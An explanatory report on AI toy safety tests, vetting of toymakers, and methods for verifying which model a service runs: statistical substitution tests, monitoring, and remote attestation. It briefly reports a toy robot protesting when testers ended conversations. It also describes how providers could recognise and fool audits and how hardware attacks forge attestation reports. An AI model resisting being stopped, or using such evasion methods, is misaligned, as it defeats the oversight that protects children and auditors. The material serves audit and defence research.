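The bear ran on an OpenAI model. After PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, which ban using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18", and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. OpenAI told Veltman that it monitors developers and enforces these rules, but its monitoring had evidently not stopped the bear's conversations before the report.

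In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys, some of which it had tested before.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Talked at length about sex, and told users where to find knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Gave them again, and told users where to find knives, bleach and plastic bags |
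| Miko 3 | Protested when testers ended a conversation | Protested less often |

Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review after PIRG's first tests. The bunny's second failure is good evidence that any changes Alilo made were not enough. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. A new toy in the 2026 tests, the GoLabs AI Panda, also gave sexually explicit answers. It gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

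The filters on both the bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on. A chatbot's reply depends on what has already been said, so a tester who asks a hundred questions, each in a new session, may never see a fault that a child might encounter after an hour with the toy. Long conversations are slow to run, however, and each provides only one independent trial, so a test that covers them properly will have a small sample.

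PIRG's results refute any claim that these toys never give children dangerous or sexual information, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is on the market. Two of seven toys (29%) gave explicit answers. Even if PIRG had chosen the seven at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

### Where the 27% figure comes from

Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs of three toys, Grem, Bondu and the Miko 3, to be inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, and unsafe role play. In some sessions, researchers tested the toys with specific questions, and in others, testers played with them freely. The researchers then rated the replies using the organisation's own rubric.

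The methodology section doesn't give the total number of outputs, or how many came from each toy or each kind of session. Without the total, a reader can't calculate a margin of error. With 100 independent outputs, the range due to chance alone would be about 19% to 36%, and with 1,000 it would be about 24% to 30%.

The mix of sessions matters more than the margin of error. Let s be the share of outputs that came from scripted questions, a the failure rate on those questions, and b the failure rate in free play. The overall failure rate is then

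s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Suppose, for illustration, that the toys failed on 50% of the scripted questions and 4% of the free play. If half the outputs came from each, the overall failure rate would be 27%. If only a tenth came from scripted questions, the same toys would have a rate of 8.6%. So 27% describes how the toys did on this test, and a parent shouldn't read it as the chance that a toy's next reply will be unsuitable.

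Common Sense Media compares this figure with its poll, in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. But the two percentages measure different things, since one is a share of replies and the other a share of parents. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, and each reply were independent, a child would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply in every ten, so nearly every family would have encountered one.

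Three things probably contribute to the gap. Parents may not have been listening, which would fit with a third of them being unsure. They may have a more relaxed standard than the rubric. The test questions may also have been much harder than the ones children ask. Publishing separate failure rates for scripted questions and free play would help a lot, because the free-play rate is closer to what parents were reporting.

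The 27% figure is evidence against a claim that a toy's guardrails block all unsuitable content. It is less relevant to Curio's statement to Veltman that its guardrails are "meticulously designed to protect kids", because that statement describes the company's effort, and carefully designed guardrails can still fail.

### Adults who pose as children

PIRG and Common Sense Media had their own researchers talk to the toys. This works for refuting a claim that a toy "never" says something, because an answer about knives is a counterexample even if an adult asked the question. Running the same test with real children would also be hard to justify ethically.

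This is a serious weakness when estimating how often children come across bad answers. A four-year-old is unlikely to ask a toy about sex, but could easily ask where the matches are. Adults also speak more clearly than children and tend to finish their questions. A filter that works well on an adult's speech might fail when a child mumbles, or the child might get a reply that makes no sense.

The Cambridge study was small, but it found faults that a scripted safety test would probably miss. One child told Gabbo that it was Gabbo's bedtime, and the toy replied that it doesn't sleep. A five-year-old said "I love you", and the toy answered with a reminder to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". A test that counted only sexual or dangerous replies would pass both replies. A guardrail may even have caused the second one.

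The study couldn't measure supervision because the children played with their parents beside them. To learn how children use a toy alone, researchers could ask families to share a few weeks of transcripts, with identifying details removed. Adult testers could then base their questions on what children said, which would also make the results much easier to convert into a rate for ordinary use.

### Toys that change after the test

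A toy's model usually runs on a server, and its maker can change the model, its instructions or its filters without touching the toy. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns shoppers that a bear they buy in November may have changed by February. PIRG's 2025 results for Kumma no longer describe the bear on sale, and the better 2026 results may not last.

Recording the firmware version isn't enough, because the part that matters most may have no public version number. Repeating the same questions every month would help catch changes, but it would also give the maker time to learn the questions.

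FoloToy knew from the 2025 report which subjects its bear, Kumma, had handled badly, so it could have improved the bear's results by blocking those subjects without making it safer in general. Kumma also did well in longer chats, where other toys' filters failed, which suggests that FoloToy did more than ban a few words. A clearer test would keep some questions secret. The tester would write 100 questions on a range of dangers, publish 50 after the first round, and ask all 100 again after the company announced a fix. If the toy passed all of the published questions but still failed ten of the secret ones, the company would have fixed the published examples but left much of the underlying fault in place.

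Companies also use good test results in their marketing. After Amazon stopped selling toys from Miko and several other brands, Miko said in a statement quoted in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails in its 2026 report. PIRG compared it with six other toys, two of which gave sexually explicit answers. Miko also said that it outperforms leading general-purpose AI models on its internal child-safety benchmarks, but the statement included no scores or test questions, and models made for adults are an easy comparison.

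Miko's third piece of evidence, its kidSAFE+ COPPA certification, concerns a law on children's data rather than what the robot says to children. The certification provides some confidence that the data is protected but doesn't guarantee it, since US senators had found that anyone on the internet could access many of the robot's audio replies to children.

### PIRG's test sign-ups

Many toymakers rent a model from an AI company through its API. In March 2026, PIRG published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, a study of how easily a toymaker could do this. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that the researchers went through the developer sign-up process at five companies, using the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

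*Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) describes a study in which PIRG researchers signed up to use models from five AI companies. The study says OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

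| Company | Rule on children | Asked about intended use at sign-up? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Under-13s may not use its own chatbot | No |
| Meta | Under-13s may not use its own chatbot | No |
| xAI | Under-13s may not use its own chatbot | No |
| Anthropic | Under-18s may not use its own chatbot | Yes |
| Google | Developers may not use its models in products for minors | No |

Most of these companies apply their age limit to users of their own chatbot. A six-year-old who talks to the same model through a teddy bear is the toymaker's customer, and other rules apply. OpenAI lets several makers of children's toys use its models and has said that they are responsible for keeping minors safe. PIRG complains in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026) that the AI companies do almost nothing to check whether toymakers can be trusted to do this.

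PIRG's test was quick and cheap, and anyone can repeat it. It was also an unusually easy case for the companies, because the customer's name included "AI Toy". But it tested only the first step. PIRG didn't sell a toy or run one for months, so the study can't show whether a company would have noticed later from the conversations that the toy was for children. Anthropic's questions may not achieve much if nobody checks the answers, since a dishonest toymaker could say that it was building a tool for accountants. Even so, the answers leave a written record of any lie. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the study, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of every customer who says they want to make a product for children.

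The study also found at least five toys on the market advertised as running on Google's Gemini models, despite Google's rule. Da Costa states as fact that more than 20 run on OpenAI's models. It is safer to treat both figures as counts of what toymakers or sellers claim, because naming a famous model helps sell a toy and customers have no simple way to check.

OpenAI replied that it has strict policies that all developers must uphold, and that it acts when it finds violations. A toymaker such as Curio vouches for its own guardrails and encourages parents to watch the conversations. Before it removed the toys, Amazon said that it requires third-party sellers to comply with the law. All of these statements could be true even if a child uses the toy alone every evening. None of the three companies claims to have checked that an adult is there. Once the toy is in a home, supervision falls to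 a parent who may not know which model it uses or who wrote its filters.

Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, wants labels on AI toys to describe the model, its training data and its guardrails, Spichak reports. Curio told CapRadio that it supports clearer industry standards on parental controls and independent evaluation. A label would put the toymaker's claim in a form that the model's developer could confirm or deny, though it wouldn't prove the claim by itself.

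FoloToy shows why this would be useful. Months after the suspension, the company still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. When PIRG asked, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG notes that FoloToy might be lying. Landymore adds that the company might have opened a new account under another name, or might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5.1 isn't one of those, so in that case FoloToy's claim would also be false. If FoloToy did open a new account, its claim could be true, and OpenAI's ban would have failed without OpenAI knowing.

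OpenAI could investigate by searching its logs for the bear's standing instructions, and FoloToy could settle most of the question by showing its bills. A parent with the bear has access to neither the logs nor the bills. Recording the bear's internet traffic would probably reveal only a connection to FoloToy's server, not which company's model that server contacts next. Any outside test of FoloToy's claim would therefore have to rely on the bear's answers.

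## Statistical tests of which model is answering

Talking to FoloToy's bear could help show whether it runs on GPT-5.1, but only if GPT-5.1's answers differ measurably from those of other models. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such differences, aiming to detect model substitution, in which a company serves a different, altered or compressed model in place of the one it names.

A provider may have honest reasons for substituting another model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save money with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory. When demand is heavy, it might send requests to a less busy model. Providers also update models quietly and make mistakes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions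 that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A safety evaluation of one model does not show whether another model served under its name is safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared official services with three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service but about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints had lower harmfulness scores than the official service, and others had scores nearly twice as high. A researcher who tested safety through a reseller could therefore overestimate or underestimate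 the official model's safety. The study found 187 academic papers that had used services like these.

### Asking the model its name and testing its abilities

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their compressed copies who they were and who had developed them, 500 times each. At most, the answers identified a model family and a developer. The models answered questions about their size or compression reliably less than 5% of the time. Adding a one-line instruction to say they were Meta's Llama made three other models much less likely to identify themselves correctly. FoloToy writes its bear's standing instructions, so the bear saying "I'm GPT-5.1" would be almost no evidence that GPT-5.1 was answering.

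Exam scores are harder to fake, and they can reveal a large downgrade. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 scored 78.2% in its 70-billion-weight version and 62.8% in its 8-billion-weight version. But a compressed copy of the larger model scored 77.8%, and it scored higher than the original on a set of hard science questions (33.2% against 29.6%). A provider can also blame a low score on its temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, if it doesn't disclose that setting.

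Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier work had found that this method could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller versions of the same model with about 80%. When the classifiers had to tell compressed copies from the originals, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Compression rounds the weights but preserves nearly all of the model's knowledge and behaviour, so there is little difference for any of these tests to detect.

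### Comparing two sets of answers

Modern tests mostly build on Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Their method compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted reference, such as published weights or the same service at an earlier date. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is that nothing differs:

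H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test.

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are between the two:

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

Similarity here is the number of positions where two answers have the same character. If both samples come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero.

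Suppose a tester asks a service to pick a number from 1 to 9, five times in January and five times in June.

| Month | Answers |
|---|---|
| January | 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 |
| June | 4, 4, 4, 4, 7 |

Each answer has only one character, so a pair scores 1 if its two answers match and 0 otherwise. Within each month, 6 of the 10 pairs match. Between the months, 4 of the 25 pairs match, so the statistic is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.88.

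To judge whether 0.88 is large, the tester pools the ten answers and splits them into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways. Twelve of these splits give a statistic of at least 0.88. If the service hadn't changed, a result this large would occur 12/252, or 4.8%, of the time, so the tester can narrowly reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. With more answers, there are too many splits to try them all, so software tries a random selection.

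In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). It almost always detected a swap to an unrelated model but was less reliable within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of swaps between some versions. Gao and colleagues also audited commercial Llama services, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that some endpoints that failed were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

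Cai and colleagues got much worse results when they used the same test to look for eight-bit compression. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when the compressed copy answered every request. Gao and colleagues included harsher four-bit compression and watermarks in their median, which probably explains much of the difference.

### When a substitute answers only some requests

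A provider can also send some requests to the model it named and the rest to a cheaper one. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with larger models, when the compressed copy answered 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate.

The formula for the MMD shows why this is so hard to detect. If a fraction ρ of answers comes from a substitute R, the mixture moves only a fraction ρ of the way from P to R. The MMD is a squared distance, so

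MMD(P, mixture) = ρ² × MMD(P, R).

At 10% substitution, the statistic is a hundredth of its value under full substitution, so a tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to distinguish it from noise.

Honest providers of the same model also give different answers because they choose different temperatures, instructions and software. When Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the most likely next word, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model. A test that treats every such difference as evidence of substitution will wrongly flag honest providers.

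*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two effects. Its test uses the named model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An unusual temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model gives a few very surprising answers. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, counts the answers with z above 3, and compares this count with the real model's counts under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

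The table gives the share of audits that detected substitution. Each audit used 200 requests. The substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, and the substitute for Gemma-4-31B was a sibling model that is cheaper to run.

| Named model and type of answer | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
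| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary answers | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. After the researchers adjusted two older methods to tolerate the same honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions on short answers. One was the MMD test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each answer from the service against about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

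When the older Qwen release ran on its developer's own platform and gave ordinary answers, *API-TAIL* detected only 7% of cases in which a quarter of requests were replaced. A test that reliably detects a substitute may therefore miss the same model when it is served another way.

The method also needs the named model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need only a reference service that they trust. They ask for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and count the answers that would be unusual for the reference. If a is the share of unusual answers from the reference, q the share from a known substitute, and f the share from the service under test, the fraction of requests going to the substitute is about

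(f − a) / (q − a).

For example, if a is 2%, q is 62% and f is 20%, the substitute is answering about 30% of requests. In tests on commercial models that differed enough to tell apart, the method detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the paper attributes to real differences in compression and software. A flag can therefore mean that a provider runs the right model differently.

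### Token probabilities and monitoring for change

Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible token a probability. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. A tester can learn much more from these numbers than from the text alone, because a small change to the weights can alter the probabilities without changing the text. Cai and colleagues judged them the strongest evidence available from software, but they vary somewhat between machines, and a tester needs a named model's weights to compare them with that model's numbers.

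Comparing a service with its own past doesn't. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Let aᵢ be the average log probability of token i in the earlier sample and bᵢ its average in the later one. With n tokens, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|).

Shuffling the two samples, as in the MMD test, shows how large S would be by chance. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the MMD test. The method was also more sensitive than the MMD test and could detect a single step of further training.

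The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Because they set a very high threshold for flagging a change, they probably missed smaller ones. Two providers replied to their questions but wouldn't discuss specific changes, so the researchers couldn't confirm what had happened.

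Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. In 2026 they developed a test for the rest that needs only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At the lowest temperature, the service returns one of the two at random, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always returns the same one. Finding such prompts takes trial and error, but at least 73% of the 131 endpoints they searched had one.

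Three replies to a single border input aren't enough to show that a model has changed, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The study therefore used five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, it found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog in which the hosting company Together AI said it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Customers who kept using the old name would have had no notice other than the changelog.

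### The missing reference copy

For a closed model, what a test can show depends on what the tester uses in place of the weights.

| Reference | What a difference shows | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same service last month | The service changed | It has probably stayed the same since then |
| The developer's own service, compared with a reseller's | The two services differ | Both probably run the same model |
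| Answers from the model that auditors evaluated | The public service differs from what they evaluated | The public probably gets the evaluated model |

If a company evaluates one model and launches another under the same name, a tester who starts monitoring on launch day could find no difference in any later comparison, because each one would compare the substitute with itself.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request versions with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can request, but some of its results on dangerous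 capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The model name returned with each answer is also just a label that the provider supplies.

A fixed version name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in name and university. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 favoured founders from elite universities in both September 2025 and September 2026, but the effect was about four-fifths as large in the second test, even though the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The cause could be a change in the weights, a filter or a default setting. This doesn't contradict the earlier monitoring of OpenAI's endpoints, which ended before most of the year that Facchini studied.

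An auditor who once had verified access to the evaluated model can supply the missing reference. During the audit, they would record several thousand answers to unpublished prompts, using the same instructions and filters that customers will get. They could later send the same prompts to the public service and run a two-sample test without holding the weights. This works only if the auditor can establish which model they tested, for example with a signature computed from its weights. They also need to save the model name returned with each answer. Facchini's software didn't do this in 2025, so the evidence for which version gave the first set of GPT-4.1 answers is the program that requested them.

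The reference may also outlast the model. Facchini tested four models in 2025. By the following September, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the test. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice. Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes rather than on a fixed date, and including the exact model version in every response.

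Abraham and Bucknall note that the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the digest and request the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run the files that the digest describes.

A tester would naturally compare the answers of FoloToy's bear with those from OpenAI's own GPT-5.1 service. But the toymaker's instructions and filters would change the bear's answers even if the bear did use GPT-5.1, so a difference alone would be weak evidence against the claim. A close match to some other model would be better evidence. OpenAI could test the claim better than any outsider because it has the weights and could calculate how likely GPT-5.1 would be to give the bear's answers.

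### Providers that recognise a test

All of these tests depend on the service treating the tester like any other customer. If a provider recognises test questions, it can answer them with the promised model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Fixed questions, such as public benchmarks or the letter "x", are the easiest to recognise. Providers can also make testing harder without singling out testers. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens, which made one-token monitoring there more expensive.

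A provider may need to alter very few answers to mislead an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a fairness audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups of people. Changing two decisions is enough to hide a one-percentage-point gap between the groups.

One remedy is to mix in canaries, questions whose correct answers the auditor knows from another source, such as the provider's public service. The auditor will notice if the provider changes its answer to a canary. But if 20 of the 400 questions are canaries and the provider changes two answers at random, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of detecting a change. The paper therefore also proposes an "oblivious" protocol, which prevents the provider from tailoring its changes to the questions in the audit.

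Testers can also make their questions look like ordinary use. *API-TAIL* used real conversations, along with code and mathematics problems, which are harder for a provider to pick out than repeated requests for random numbers. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving approved testers private ones, although they expect this only to reduce the problem.

Even testers who use private questions may be forbidden by contract from running the test. Six of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader rules against using their services to compete with them. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under one of these broader rules, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testers who work in good faith, publish their methods, have no commercial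 aim and notify the provider within a set period.

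## Signed hardware reports: how remote attestation works and how it has been broken

Remote attestation lets a provider offer customers evidence of what it runs, even if it forbids them to benchmark its service. The server's processor signs a description of the software it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. The check doesn't depend on the model's answers, so a server can't pass it by imitating the expected answers.

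### What the processor signs

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the administrators. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which developers had to write specially. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one server, can normally read all of their memory, but with TDX or SEV-SNP it should see only encrypted data. Intel plans to phase out SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

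Each chip contains a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. The chip maker issues certificates showing that signatures based on this key come from a genuine chip. When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software it loads. Computers start in stages, so the chip can combine the stages into one running value r:

r(new) = H(r(old) ‖ H(next component)),

where H is the function that computes digests and ‖ joins two pieces of data. An operator who loads a malicious component can't erase its effect on r afterwards.

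In simplified form, an attestation report is a signed list of four items:

(m, s, n, k).

Here m is the digest of the software, s describes the security settings, n is a random number that the verifier has just sent, and k is a digest of an encryption key created inside the TEE. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip maker's certificates and compares m with a reference value, the digest it expects. It also checks that n is the number it sent, which stops the operator from reusing an old report. It should reject any report in which s shows debugging switched on, because a TEE's debugging mode lets the operator read its memory.

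An internet standard names the parties in remote attestation. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes them as follows, and the last column shows who usually fills each role in a cloud AI service.

| Role | Task | Usually filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The server |
| Endorser | Certifies that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA |
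| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected digests | The company that wrote the server's software |
| Verifier | Checks the report against the certificates and expected digests | A program on the customer's computer, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Decides whether to send data | The customer |

The third role is awkward when the company making the claim also supplies the expected digests. If its code is public, anyone can build the software and compute the digest independently. If the code is secret, a matching digest shows only that the server runs some particular file. Running the audit inside secure hardware could solve this problem.

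### One request, from the customer to the model

The AI company Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, and its documentation, *Remote Attestation*, describes how a request travels. On servers with AMD processors, it works like this:

1. The server starts inside a TEE, with its graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, in a protected mode of its own. Both chips record digests of what they load.
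2. Software in the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays in protected memory, and the attestation report covers the public one.
3. A checking program on the customer's computer sends the server a fresh random number and gets the report back.
4. The program checks the processor's part of the report against AMD's certificates. For the GPU's part, it consults NVIDIA's verification service. It then compares the digests with a signed list of approved values.
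5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the request with the public key. Cohere's network can forward the request but can't read it.
6. The TEE decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

On Intel servers, an Intel service does most of the checking and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. Intel is both the endorser and the verifier, so the customer depends on it for both roles. Intel offers cryptographic evidence that its checking service runs unmodified code, but that evidence comes from Intel's SGX hardware.

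The checking program comes from Cohere, so a customer who distrusts the company should inspect the program or write another. Relying on the vendor's program would be a bigger problem with a talking toy, because the toymaker writes the firmware and a parent has no good way of knowing whether it checks the report or ignores the result. A regulator or testing laboratory could request a report from the toymaker's server and check it without seeing anyone's conversations, but it would still have to establish that the toys in people's homes connect to that server.

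### Claims that a report can support

A report can support several claims about a deployment, provided that the measured software and settings cover them.

| Claim about the server | What the verifier needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It runs this code | A digest of everything it loads, and source code that produces the same digest | Whether the code has faults |
| It runs this model | A digest of the weights, which measured code computes as it loads them | Whether these weights are the ones the company evaluated |
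| Every message passes through a filter | Measured code that offers no route around the filter | How often the filter fails |
| It can contact only these addresses | Network rules included in the measured settings | What the machines at those addresses do |
| It stores nothing | Measured code with no means of saving data or sending it elsewhere | Copies made before the data arrived |

The second row needs care because the standard digest often doesn't cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, describes a general-purpose program that decrypts and runs whatever model its owner supplies, so the program's digest would be the same for every model. For the report to identify the model, the program would also have to compute a digest of the weights and include it. Cohere's list of measurements covers the firmware, operating system, model-serving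 software and container policy (rules on which programs may run), but doesn't mention the weights separately.

Even a digest of the weights can mislead. Gloria Z warns that if a program computes the digest before it compresses the weights, the digest won't describe the model that answers queries. A badly designed scheme could also give two different models the same digest, for example if it leaves out the order in which the weights fit together.

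For the fourth and fifth rows, the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design gives the TEE only one outside connection, a predefined tunnel to the host machine. Other programs on the host fetch the encrypted weights and relay messages. A reader of the source code can check what the TEE sends through the tunnel. This check supports the claim "we keep no recordings" much better than an inspection of the storage system the company chooses to show.

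Remote attestation probably fails most easily when the measurement leaves something out. A server's behaviour can depend on small settings, such as a switch that turns on extra logging. If the digest doesn't cover that switch, the operator can flip it and the report will still match. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's system for private AI processing. The company Tinfoil addresses it by including in the launch measurement both a configuration file and a small program that runs first and enforces the file's requirements.

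### Other machines and the people using the service

An attestation report covers only one TEE. The operator could run a second TEE with a different model on the same server, and finding it would require accounting for all the company's computers.

Data can also leave a TEE legitimately. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is running the expected software. The assistant gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude through the ordinary API, so the user's messages go to Anthropic's servers, which the attestation report doesn't cover. Similarly, a toymaker that rents its model could show that its own server keeps no recordings of children, but not that the model's developer keeps none.

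Attestation cannot help verify a claim that a toy runs offline, because a toy that depends on an attested server does not run offline.

Attestation cannot verify the supervision claim either, because an adult can pass an age check and then hand the toy to a four-year-old. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could refuse access without a cryptographic proof of age from an independent identity checker. A verifier could then confirm that nobody had removed this check, but not who uses the toy after someone passes it.

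### Which AI services offer attestation

By June 2026, Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil had AI services of this kind in production, according to Gloria Z. Outsiders can check some of these services much more thoroughly than others.

| Service or design | Status | What outsiders can examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | On sale | Open source code that anyone can rebuild, approved digests in a public log, and an attestation certificate with every answer | No separate mention of a digest of the weights |
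| WhatsApp's Private Processing | In production | Meta's published design and an outside audit | Meta controls both the app and the service |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published in June 2025 | The design itself | No evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way |

Cohere's public log makes it harder to prepare a special version of the software for one customer, because any version that passes the customer's check must match a release whose signature is in the log, where others can see it.

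The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper also shows that the phrase "confidential inference" is ambiguous. A company can use TEEs to hide its weights from the cloud provider that hosts them, to hide users' messages from the companies involved, or both. In one version of the design, the cloud provider decrypts each message before passing it into the TEE, so the developer could truthfully say that it uses confidential computing even though the provider can read everything users type. The paper also allows an arrangement in which only the developer and the cloud provider can audit the source code, so users still have to trust the two companies.

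None of these documents shows that customers can check attestation for GPT, Claude or Gemini on their ordinary APIs. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers lets outsiders confirm which model is answering, which suggests that the main services don't offer attestation. For now, it seems to be limited to separate privacy products. The APIs that toymakers typically use would have to add it before anyone could test a claim like FoloToy's this way.

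One obstacle is that a large model runs across many GPUs, so the protected area has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The design paper leaves those connections out of its scope.

### How researchers have broken the guarantees

A TEE is supposed to stop the operator from reading its memory, changing it or getting a false report about it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke each of these guarantees on chips that cloud companies use. False reports are the most serious failure for testing deployment claims, because they let an operator run any software under the approved version's digest.

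Several attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating, which let them sign false reports for any machine. They also passed off a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran an unprotected chatbot application that still passed attestation. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's TEE, so a failure in the processor undermines the GPU as well.

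An attack called WireTap had done something similar to older Intel servers a month earlier. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company whose blockchain uses TEEs.

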